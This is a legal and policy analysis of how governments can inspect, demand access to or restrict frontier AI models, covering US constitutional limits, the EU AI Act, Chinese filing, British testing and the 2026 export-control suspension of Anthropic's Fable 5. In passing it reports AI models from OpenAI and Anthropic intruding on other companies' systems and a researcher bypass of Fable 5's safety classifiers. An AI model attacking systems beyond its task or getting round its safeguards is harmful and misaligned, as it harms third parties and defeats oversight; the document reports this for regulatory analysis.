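The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that such property can include trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to get its pesticides registered. The agency wanted to publish some of the data and use some to judge rivals' applications. The outcome for each set of data depended on the legal protections in force when Monsanto filed it.

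| When Monsanto filed | What the law provided | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No promise of secrecy | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Secrecy for data marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| From 1 October 1978 | Published terms for using and disclosing data | No |

In the middle period, Monsanto reasonably expected the agency to keep its secrets. After 1978, it knew the terms when it filed, and in return it got permission to sell a dangerous product. A separate federal statute makes it a crime for officials to reveal trade secrets without authority, but the Court did not treat the statute as a promise of secrecy to Monsanto.

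The federal AI bills differ in how they protect confidential information. The FRONTIER Act exempts verifiers' reports and supporting material from freedom-of-information requests, which resembles the promise of 1972. For incident reports, it only tells officials to limit access, so a developer would have to rely on the general exemption for trade secrets. The U.S. Senate's Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, has no confidentiality clause, even for model weights.

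A developer that files without a promise of confidentiality has a weaker claim against the government, but later cases make it risky for a government to rely on withholding that promise. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), officials had demanded part of farmers' raisin crop as a condition of selling the rest. The Supreme Court said that selling raisins is not a special government benefit, and distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides. In 2002, a federal appeals court in Boston blocked a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of cigarettes, so a government can lose even when the product is dangerous.

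A frontier model with strong hacking abilities seems closer to a hazardous pesticide than to raisins, the two products the Supreme Court contrasted in Horne v. Department of Agriculture. But its developer can already sell it without a licence, so the developer would argue that the government was offering nothing in return for its trade secrets. That argument would be strongest against a law that made the weights public, because publication would destroy their value as a secret. A court would probably be much more willing to accept a requirement to file technical data confidentially. Even if the developer won, the usual remedy against the federal government is compensation, so a takings claim rarely stops the filing.

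### Inspectors on the property

Physical access raises a separate takings problem. A California regulation let union organisers enter farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year to speak to workers. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held six to three that the regulation took the farmers' right to exclude people from their land, however little it cost them.

The Court made an exception for most health and safety inspections. The government can generally require a business to allow reasonable inspections as a condition of a permit, licence or registration, provided the condition is connected to the risk and roughly proportionate to it. Because the exception covers registration, Congress could make inspection a condition of being on a federal AI register without first creating a full licensing system.

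A week-long inspection at Alder after an incident should fit this exception. Permanent inspectors with free office space, as at nuclear plants, would be harder to justify, because they would stay far longer than the union organisers and because an AI developer doesn't hold a reactor operator's licence. Congress could reduce the risk by paying rent or by having inspectors use a monitored login instead of an office. Market access alone may also be too weak a benefit to support the condition, for the reason the Court gave in the raisin case.

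### Finding the power in an old statute

Federal agencies have only the powers that Congress gives them. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims power over a matter of vast economic and political significance needs clear authority from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to reject an Environmental Protection Agency plan to shift electricity generation away from coal. The agency had relied on a little-used section of an old statute to claim a new kind of power, and Congress had repeatedly declined to pass similar programmes.

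In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that an emergency-powers statute did not authorise President Trump's tariffs. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, and the other three reached the same result by reading the text in the ordinary way. An administration can therefore lose such a case even before judges who dislike the doctrine. Since 2024 courts have also stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

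The major questions doctrine poses a moderate threat to reporting requirements under section 705 of the Defense Production Act. A quarterly questionnaire for a handful of companies, like the one proposed in 2024, would hardly transform the economy. A permanent inspectorate that could hold up new models would be much more vulnerable. Its opponents could also cite bills that Congress has considered but not passed, as the challengers did in *West Virginia*.

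A new statute can largely remove the problem by stating which developers it covers, which agency may inspect them, what inspectors may examine and what happens if a developer refuses. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill does some of this well by expressly naming model weights. It also lets the Energy Secretary propose a new definition of the systems it covers, but the definition takes effect only if Congress enacts a resolution approving it. This avoids a dispute over delegated power but makes the definition almost as slow to change as any other law. State agencies acting under state law, such as New York's new office, don't face the federal doctrine.

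### Redrafting one clause

Section 4 of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill is a good clause to test against constitutional limits because it is short and demanding. A developer must provide, "on request, materials and information necessary to carry out the program", or face a ban on release and a fine of at least $1 million a day.

The bill's most serious fault is that it provides no review before the penalty starts, the same fault that invalidated the Los Angeles hotel rule in *Patel*. A developer could sue at once, but if the court took 60 days and ruled against it, the developer would owe at least $60 million. By comparison, a hotel owner under the Los Angeles rule risked a $1,000 fine and six months in jail.

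The clause also sets no limit on how often or for what reasons the department may request materials, so it would probably fail the regularity part of the *Burger* test. It has no rule on secrecy or on other uses of the weights, which leaves it open to a takings claim. The phrase "other aspects" of a model could be read to demand opinions as well as facts. Finally, the clause covers only materials that the developer hands over. It doesn't mention entering data centres, so the department would have to argue that the clause implies that power.

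A version with a better chance might read:

1. As a condition of registration, a developer shall let the Secretary examine its frontier models, and the premises, systems and records it uses to train, test and store them, to check compliance with this Act.
2. The Secretary shall inspect each registered developer once a year under a published plan, and may inspect again within 30 days of a reported incident or on specific evidence of a violation.
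3. Inspectors shall serve a written demand that gives their purpose and lists the places, records and models they wish to examine. The developer shall immediately preserve everything listed and record a hash of each weights file.
4. The developer may object in a federal district court within three days. The court shall rule within ten more days. No penalty for refusing access runs before the ruling.
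5. The Secretary may instead obtain a warrant from a magistrate judge, without notice to the developer, by showing that the inspection satisfies paragraph 2.
6. Inspectors shall test models on the developer's machines. They may remove a copy of the weights only if a court finds that a necessary test is impossible there.
7. The Secretary shall keep trade secrets confidential and use them only to enforce this Act.
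8. The developer shall supply existing records and answer questions of fact. It need not publish anything or give an opinion on whether a risk is acceptable.
9. A developer that disobeys a court's ruling or warrant, or breaks paragraph 3, shall pay up to $1 million a day, in an amount set by a federal court.

An objection under paragraph 4 could delay access by 13 days, which is long enough to destroy evidence, so the duty to preserve it starts at once. Paragraph 5 still allows surprise inspections without relying on the exception for closely regulated industries. A court sets the fine because in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) the Supreme Court held that a defendant facing civil penalties for securities fraud was entitled to a jury, which an agency's own tribunal doesn't have. Employees could still refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them, a right the company lacks.

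Paragraph 6 would be the hardest for the Energy Department to accept. Its bill calls for classified testing, and officials would not want to run secret questions about nuclear weapons on Alder's machines. They would have to persuade a judge that they needed a copy, and Alder could then claim compensation for it.

Paragraph 7 would also give developers the kind of confidentiality promise that Monsanto had between 1972 and 1978, so the government might have to compensate them if a later Congress decided to make public the data collected under the paragraph.

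## Powers in the European Union, China and the United Kingdom

The European Commission can already make the kinds of demands that Congress is still debating. Its powers come from the AI Act, a 2024 EU law. They cover any company offering a model in the EU, wherever it is based (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). China checks AI services before the public can use them, mainly for the content they produce. Britain tests frontier models only if the developer agrees, although a surveillance law lets ministers secretly order a company to build access into its products.

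### Notifying the Commission

The AI Act places some duties on every general-purpose model and heavier ones on models with "systemic risk". It presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws. The Commission can also designate models below its threshold. The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. CSIS points out that these risks include large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, which the American state bills leave out.

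Under Articles 51 and 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold of 10^25 operations or of learning that a model will cross it. The 100,000-chip cluster from the registration example would reach the threshold in about three days. For a run of that size, the deadline depends on when the developer settled its training plan, which officials can learn only from its internal records. The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, but the heavier duties apply if the Commission disagrees.

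The Act has no revenue test, so Birch, the invented company with one product, would have to notify if it sold in Europe. Cedar, which sells nothing, is a harder case. The Act defines a provider as someone who puts a model on the EU market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they reach the market. Commission guidance from July 2025 treats a model's life as beginning with its main training run, so the Act would cover a company that plans to sell in Europe later. A company with no such plan would probably have no obligations.

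### From a request for documents to a recall

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls informal talks with developers "a first tool of choice". If talks fail, Article 91 lets the Commission request technical documents and any other information it needs to judge compliance.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can also conduct its own evaluation of a model. *Article 92* allows this if the documents were insufficient or if the office is investigating systemic risk, for instance after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The office must first consult a board of member states' representatives. Its request for access must state the legal basis, the reasons, the deadline and the fine for refusing.

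Article 92 mentions only interfaces, source code and "further appropriate technical means". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives a longer list, including the weights, the computers that host the model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging of what the evaluators do. This keeps the test questions secret, but those logs also help the developer notice someone copying the weights. It would be safer for an independent body to keep the logs under seal.

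Outside experts may carry out the evaluations. The Commission must consider whether they have had contracts with any AI provider over at least the past 12 months. Because the field is so small, a strict reading of this test would exclude many of the best candidates. The developer can also object to a particular expert.

Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can then request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A request to reduce a systemic risk requires "serious and substantiated concern" arising from an evaluation, while a recall, though more drastic, need only be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect strong reasons for a recall, because EU law requires the Commission to act proportionately. Recalling a closed model means cutting off European users. A recall would achieve much less if people had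 already downloaded the model's weights.

A developer can avoid a formal request by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to how companies settle EU competition cases.

A developer that ignores one of these demands, which the Act calls requests, risks a fine. The maximum in the European Commission's *Article 101* is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The article applies this cap to every breach, although Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 percent for withholding information or access. The article also mentions periodic penalty payments but sets no rate for them, so the Commission has no clear equivalent of the daily fines in the American bills.

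The implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a preliminary finding that the developer broke the Act. A developer might object that the Commission gave itself this power in a procedural regulation, since Article 93 provides only for requests. Articles 91 to 93 do not give officials the right to enter a building or question employees, a right they have in competition cases.

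### A late notice and a refused request

Suppose Alder, the invented company with a popular chatbot, sells in Europe and had a worldwide turnover of €4 billion last year. On 1 February 2027 it settles the plan for a new model that will far exceed the threshold. It notifies the Commission on 10 May, 12 weeks after the deadline, and releases the model in September. In October it refuses to explain how it contains models during tests.

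| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Notification (Article 52) | The deadline passes on 15 February, so Alder is already in breach |
| Request (Article 91) | The Commission gives Alder four weeks to answer, and Alder refuses |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | The Commission consults the board, orders access to the weights and appoints two experts; Alder complies |
| Measures (Article 93) | The experts find weak safeguards; Alder offers to fix them, and the Commission makes the offer binding |
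| Preliminary findings (Article 101) | Alder sees the evidence and has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages |
| Fine (Article 101) | The Commission can impose up to €120 million |
| Appeal | The EU courts can cancel, reduce or increase the fine |

The €120 million cap is 3 percent of Alder's turnover. Article 101 doesn't make clear whether the cap applies once or to each breach. In competition law, the Commission has fined companies separately for separate infringements. Doing the same here would raise the maximum to €240 million, covering the late notice and the refusal. The actual fine would probably be much lower, because the Commission must consider Alder's commitments and how serious the breaches were.

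The €15 million alternative sets the maximum fine for companies with a turnover below €500 million. If Birch had a turnover of €90 million, it could face a fine of €15 million, or almost 17 percent of its turnover.

Alder pays nothing until it has had a chance to reply, so the procedure avoids the main fault of the Los Angeles hotel rule. But no judge approves the demand for access beforehand. If Alder thought the demand was unlawful, it would have to sue and ask the court to suspend it.

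### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make models already on the market before August 2025 comply with them.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, would not name the recipients. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that she wanted to know how the companies prevented people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored a model's use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. A company that ignores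 a first request gets a second, and risks a fine if it ignores that too.

On 11 September a Commission spokesman said models could be recalled "in extreme cases", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). He was referring to the summer's intrusions by OpenAI and Anthropic models. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

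*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not announced an evaluation, a recall or a fine.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Stanciuc notes that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the intrusions could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exemption doesn't apply to testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as trying out a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended these models to attack other companies.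 The Commission's case would be strongest if a model involved was already on sale in Europe, since the duty to manage its risks would then apply, and much weaker if the model was experimental. The question affects more than two companies, since Google disclosed a similar incident in September, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

Staffing may limit the Commission as much as the law does. Before its enforcement powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Forty people can read a few developers' replies but would struggle to evaluate several frontier models at once.

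### High-risk systems

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. Article 49 requires the provider of most such systems to register itself and the system in an EU database before putting the system on the market. Article 71 lets the public search most of the database, but entries on policing, migration and border control go into a restricted section.

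National market authorities enforce these rules. Article 74 gives them access to a system's documentation and training data. They can demand the source code only if they need it to check compliance and have found tests and documents insufficient. The Commission doesn't have to meet that condition when it investigates the systemic risk of a general-purpose model.

Most of this does not apply yet. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. It postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Commission can already evaluate a frontier model, but the rules for a hiring tool built on it won't apply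 for another year.

### Filing and security assessment in China

China regulates AI services offered to the public but mostly does not regulate models that companies keep to themselves. Since March 2022, providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within 10 working days of launch. The filing includes the type of algorithm, the provider's own assessment of it and a description for the public. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, added a security assessment for such generative services, which include almost any public chatbot.

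A technical standard issued in February 2024 describes the assessment, and a national standard based on it followed in 2025. The developer needs a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. In a sample of 1,000 questions, at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of forbidden questions. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of a sample of questions it should answer, so a developer cannot pass with a chatbot that refuses everything.

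China therefore has the kind of pass mark that American officials lack, but only because its standard measures something easier. The standard lists 31 risks, mostly concerning political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and personal rights, so a model could pass even if it were very good at breaking into computers.

The procedure is formally a filing rather than a licence, but in practice companies wait for approval before they open a chatbot to the public, as Baidu did in August 2023. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials had visited developers' offices to question their models, and that companies could spend months making adjustments before passing. Companies that build a product on someone else's approved model usually go through a simpler registration with the provincial authorities.

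The regulator counted 302 approved services at the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025, as well as about 300 simpler registrations. It publishes the names of the services, but not their assessments or the applications it turned down, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate.

After launch, the Interim Measures require a developer to cooperate with inspectors, explain its training data and algorithms, and give technical help. Broader laws also require organisations to assist state intelligence work (the National Intelligence Law of 2017) and to cooperate when police or security agencies need data (the Data Security Law of 2021). Lawyers disagree about what the intelligence law can compel organisations to do, partly because it also requires the agencies to act lawfully and respect rights. There is no well-documented case of the state using either law to obtain a model's weights,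 but such an order would probably be secret.

### Testing by agreement in Britain

The AI Security Institute, part of the British government's science department, has no legal power to demand a model. It and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release in late 2024. By the end of 2025, the British institute had evaluated more than 30 models.

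Developers were slow to cooperate at first. Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading developers had not given the institute early access, despite pledges at the Bletchley Park summit the previous November. Developers now have more reason to take part, because they get free testing from specialists who can draw on classified knowledge of attackers. But they can still decline, or set conditions on what the institute sees and publishes.

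The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the developers of the most powerful AI models. The new government repeated the plan more vaguely that July, then kept postponing it, and had not introduced a frontier AI bill by the start of 2026. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has proposed a bill to create an AI regulator, but private members' bills rarely pass without government support.

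### The secret notice to Apple

British ministers have much stronger powers over communications companies. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can issue a technical capability notice, which requires a company to maintain the ability to carry out surveillance warrants. The notice can require the company to remove encryption that the company itself applied. A senior judge must approve the notice, and the company may not reveal its existence without permission.

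In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Apple had received a notice in January about Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts a user's online backups so that even Apple can't read them. The notice sought a lasting means of access, whereas the FBI's 2016 case against Apple had concerned a single iPhone. Apple did not build a way in. Two weeks after the report, it stopped offering the setting to new British users and said that existing users would have to turn it off.

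Apple also challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court for surveillance cases. The Home Office wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret, but in April 2025 the tribunal allowed its bare details to be published. In August Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. In October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a second notice in September, limited to the backups of British users, so American pressure had apparently narrowed the demand. Apple was still not offering the setting to new users in Britain.

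The developer of a chatbot could plausibly receive a similar notice, because the 2016 Act covers services that store or manage communications. The notice could require the developer to keep users' conversations readable for investigators, but it would be a poor way to obtain the model's weights, since such notices exist to support surveillance warrants.

### Secrecy, courts and foreign developers

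| | Legal basis | Secrecy | Judicial review | Foreign developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Legislation and a detailed procedure | Public rules, confidential evidence | Full review of fines, after the decision | Covered if they offer a model in the EU |
| Chinese filing | Administrative rules and a technical standard | Public list of approvals, unpublished assessments | Possible in law, little sign of it in practice | Covered if they serve the public in mainland China |
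| British testing | Agreement | Whatever the parties agree to publish | Little to review | Covered if they agree |
| British capability notice | Legislation | The company may not reveal it | A judge approves it first; a tribunal hears complaints | Covered if they serve British users, but harder to enforce |

A judge must approve a British notice in advance, a safeguard that an EU demand for access lacks. The notice's secrecy undermines this safeguard, because the judge decides without hearing from the users the notice affects. The EU procedure is the better model for American legislators because it gives the company reasons, evidence and a full appeal against any fine, although it is slow, as are the FDA's warning letters.

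Foreign developers can escape many of these powers by leaving the market. An AI developer could withdraw a model from Europe, as Apple withdrew one feature from one country, although the Commission would normally have five years to fine the developer for earlier breaches. China depends less on a foreign company's cooperation because its regulator can have the service blocked.

The developer's own government may also block access. In June 2026, the United States barred foreigners from using Anthropic's models. If it did so again and the Commission demanded access to one of those models for European evaluators, Anthropic could face a European fine for refusing or American penalties for complying.

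## Using export controls to stop a model

The Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026 with a letter based on export-control law. Congress wrote that law to keep American technology away from foreign armies and rivals. Lawyers still disagree about whether the law lets officials decide who may use a chatbot.

### Lists, licences and letters

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls dual-use exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its Export Administration Regulations. An exporter first looks for its product on the Commerce Control List, where every entry has a five-character code. The first digit gives the field (4 is computers) and the letter gives the kind of item (D is software, E is technology). The code and the destination determine whether the exporter needs a licence, so the same machine tool might need one for China but not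 for Canada. Most ordinary goods are not on the list and need a licence only if the country, the buyer or the intended use is forbidden.

BIS shares licence applications with the Defense, State and Energy departments, and the rules allow up to 90 days for a decision. Anyone who wilfully exports without a required licence can go to prison for up to 20 years. BIS can also fine a company for an honest mistake. The maximum fine for each violation is more than $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher.

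Technology can count as exported without leaving the country. If an engineer in California shows a Chinese colleague the design of a controlled chipmaking machine, the law treats this as an export to China, called a deemed export. The rule doesn't apply if the colleague is a permanent resident of the United States.

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an is-informed letter. The letter is confidential and takes effect immediately, without public comment. BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before issuing a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. In August 2022, for example, it sent Nvidia a letter about the company's best AI chips, and public restrictions followed in October. HSF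 Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that Nvidia received further letters in 2025.

### When encryption was a munition

Officials have tried before to control software that anyone could copy. Until 1996 the State Department's munitions list included most encryption software alongside tanks and missiles, because American spies wanted to keep reading foreign messages. Companies could generally export mass-market programs only with weak keys, typically 40 bits long, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley used 250 workstations to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

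The rules also treated printed code and code on disk differently. In 1994 the State Department let Philip Karn, an engineer, export a textbook that printed the source code of several encryption programs, but refused to let him export a disk containing the same code. A federal judge upheld the refusal in 1996. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed source code of PGP, an email encryption program, and rebuilt the program there without breaking American law.

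Daniel Bernstein, another Berkeley graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, with a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he would need an arms-export licence, and he sued. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held by two votes to one that his source code was speech, because cryptographers use code to explain ideas much as mathematicians use equations. It struck down the licensing rules as a prior restraint, since officials could refuse a licence without clear standards, a firm deadline or review by a court. The panel stressed that it was not calling all software expressive. Within five months the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing.

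Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but allowed the government to regulate what the code does for a substantial reason unrelated to suppressing ideas. It sent the case back to the district court to consider the new export rules. *Junger*, unlike *Bernstein*, is still binding in its own circuit.

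Meanwhile the government was relaxing its controls. In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list. Companies could then export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way for officials to recover the keys, a condition the government dropped in 1998. From January 2000 they could sell mass-market encryption of any strength to most countries after a single technical review, and anyone could post public source code after notifying the government. By then the controls were achieving little. A 1999 survey had counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries.

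In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) treats the government's power to control intangible code as settled by this history. Export law does reach such code, but the courts never finally decided how far the First Amendment limits these controls.

### What the code cases imply for weights

The courts in *Bernstein* and *Junger* treated source code as protected speech because people write it and read it, but nobody reads a model's weights. Printed at 5,000 numbers to a page, the weights of a model with 1 trillion parameters would fill 200 million pages. A reader could learn cryptography from the textbook in *Karn*, but would learn nothing from the printed weights, not even what the model could do.

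A later case, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), is somewhat more helpful to developers. The Second Circuit held that even object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, can be speech. But it upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did. By that reasoning, model weights might count as speech, but a control aimed at a model's hacking ability would probably still survive a First Amendment challenge.

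A model's answers have a much stronger claim to First Amendment protection than its weights, since they are text that people read. Developers can also cite the procedural part of *Bernstein*, in which the panel objected to licensing without clear standards, firm deadlines or court review. Those objections would apply equally to an is-informed letter that restricted speech. However, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion, so a court could adopt its reasoning but would not have to.

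The government first tried to control model weights directly in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The AI Diffusion Rule gave weights a code on the control list, 4E091, and required licences to send them to most of the world. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one and any weights that were already public. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, saying the rule would have stifled American innovation.

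BIS had no entry for model weights in force when it acted in June 2026. Even the 2025 rule had applied only to the weights, so customers could still use a model through an interface. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the June letter went further and treated both the model and access to it as subject to control.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

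On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went only to a small group of vetted partners. Fable 5 went to the public with extra protection, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests and block the answers.

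The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic needed a licence to send either model abroad, to move it between or within foreign countries, or to release it to a foreign person in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could apply through BIS's usual website, and the requirement would last until BIS sent another letter.

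Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone and left its older models running. The potential penalties help explain why it cut off everyone. If BIS had treated each foreign user as a separate violation, missing 1,000 of them could have cost the company more than $300 million.

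Applying for licences would not have restored access quickly, because BIS handles only about 40,000 applications a year for all American exports and Anthropic had hundreds of millions of customers. Even friendly governments lost access. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute was evaluating the models when they went offline.

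On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It left the controls on Fable 5 in place. A third letter, on 30 June, lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

Lutnick based the third letter on three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity. The detailed terms remain undisclosed. The letter "reserves the right" to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

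Anthropic's announcement, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), went further than the three commitments. The company promised government testers earlier access to models that significantly advance national security capabilities, and to those models' safeguards. It also offered computing capacity for government research. By then it had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported bypass in more than 99 percent of cases but also wrongly blocked ordinary coding requests more often.

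### Two accounts of one bypass

The government based its case on a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser whose account Rozenshtein relays, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He said the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that the administration imposed the export control reluctantly, as a last resort. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

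Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* collects two further grounds from press reports. Politico reported that senior officials had told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the NSA had verified the bypass. Semafor, citing a single source, reported that officials also suspected a China-linked group had used the model. Anthropic said nobody had raised that suspicion with it.

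Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on 12 June, said the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said other public models could find the same flaws. The company argued that recalling a model over a narrow bypass would, if applied to everyone, "essentially halt all new model deployments".

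Anthropic later published test results to support this. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had all found the flaws in Amazon's report. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and all eight other models that Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

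Anthropic ran these tests itself, and its first statement had not mentioned the exploit code, but the government published no evidence to contradict the results. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of the risks. He said CAISI carries out such assessments. Yet according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

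The public evidence therefore supports Anthropic's view of how serious this bypass was, but it doesn't settle whether officials were right to act before they knew this. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5, and three days after the release nobody could be sure that a method with harmless results would not soon be improved. That risk might have justified a short suspension, but it is harder to see why officials kept Fable 5 offline for 18 days without publishing their reasons.

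### The two legal grounds

The letter relied on two provisions. The first is 15 CFR 744.22, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers*, which covers the military intelligence services of Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and a few other countries, such as Iran and North Korea. Paragraph (b) lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a licence by letter when it sees an "unacceptable risk" that an item will be diverted to those services.

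Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for this finding, but knows of no precedent for using such a finding to cover every foreigner. The government could reply that a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account in any country under any name. That is a fair argument for a broad restriction on anonymous customers, but not for restricting Anthropic's own Canadian or British engineers, whose identities the company knows.

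The second provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and expressly allows it to do so by informing one person. That wording fits an is-informed letter well. But the provision applies only to technologies that the government has identified through a process set out earlier in section 4817. Several departments must take part in that process, the public must have a chance to comment, and officials must consider how far other countries have developed the technology.

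Kessler testified that the June letter went through no interagency review and didn't need one. That may be true of is-informed letters in general, but it is a weak answer to section 4817. The government's best reply would be that BIS invited comments on AI in 2018, when it published a list of possible emerging technologies. But naming an entire field in a request for comments is very different from identifying two models eight years later.

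Both provisions also apply only if the models are items that export law covers. The regulations define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. According to Mayer Brown, the letter didn't identify that other item.

### Whether an answer is an export

Even if the models are controlled technology, Anthropic needed a licence only if letting someone use them through an interface, without giving them the weights, is an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. When BIS revised the definition in 2016, it explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology.

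| What the foreign person receives | Treatment under the regulations |
|---|---|
| A copy of controlled weights, sent abroad | An export |
| Controlled source code, shown in the United States | A deemed export |
| Object code, handed over in the United States | Not a deemed export |
| The use of software on an American company's server | Not an export, according to BIS opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 |
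| An answer from a model | Disputed |

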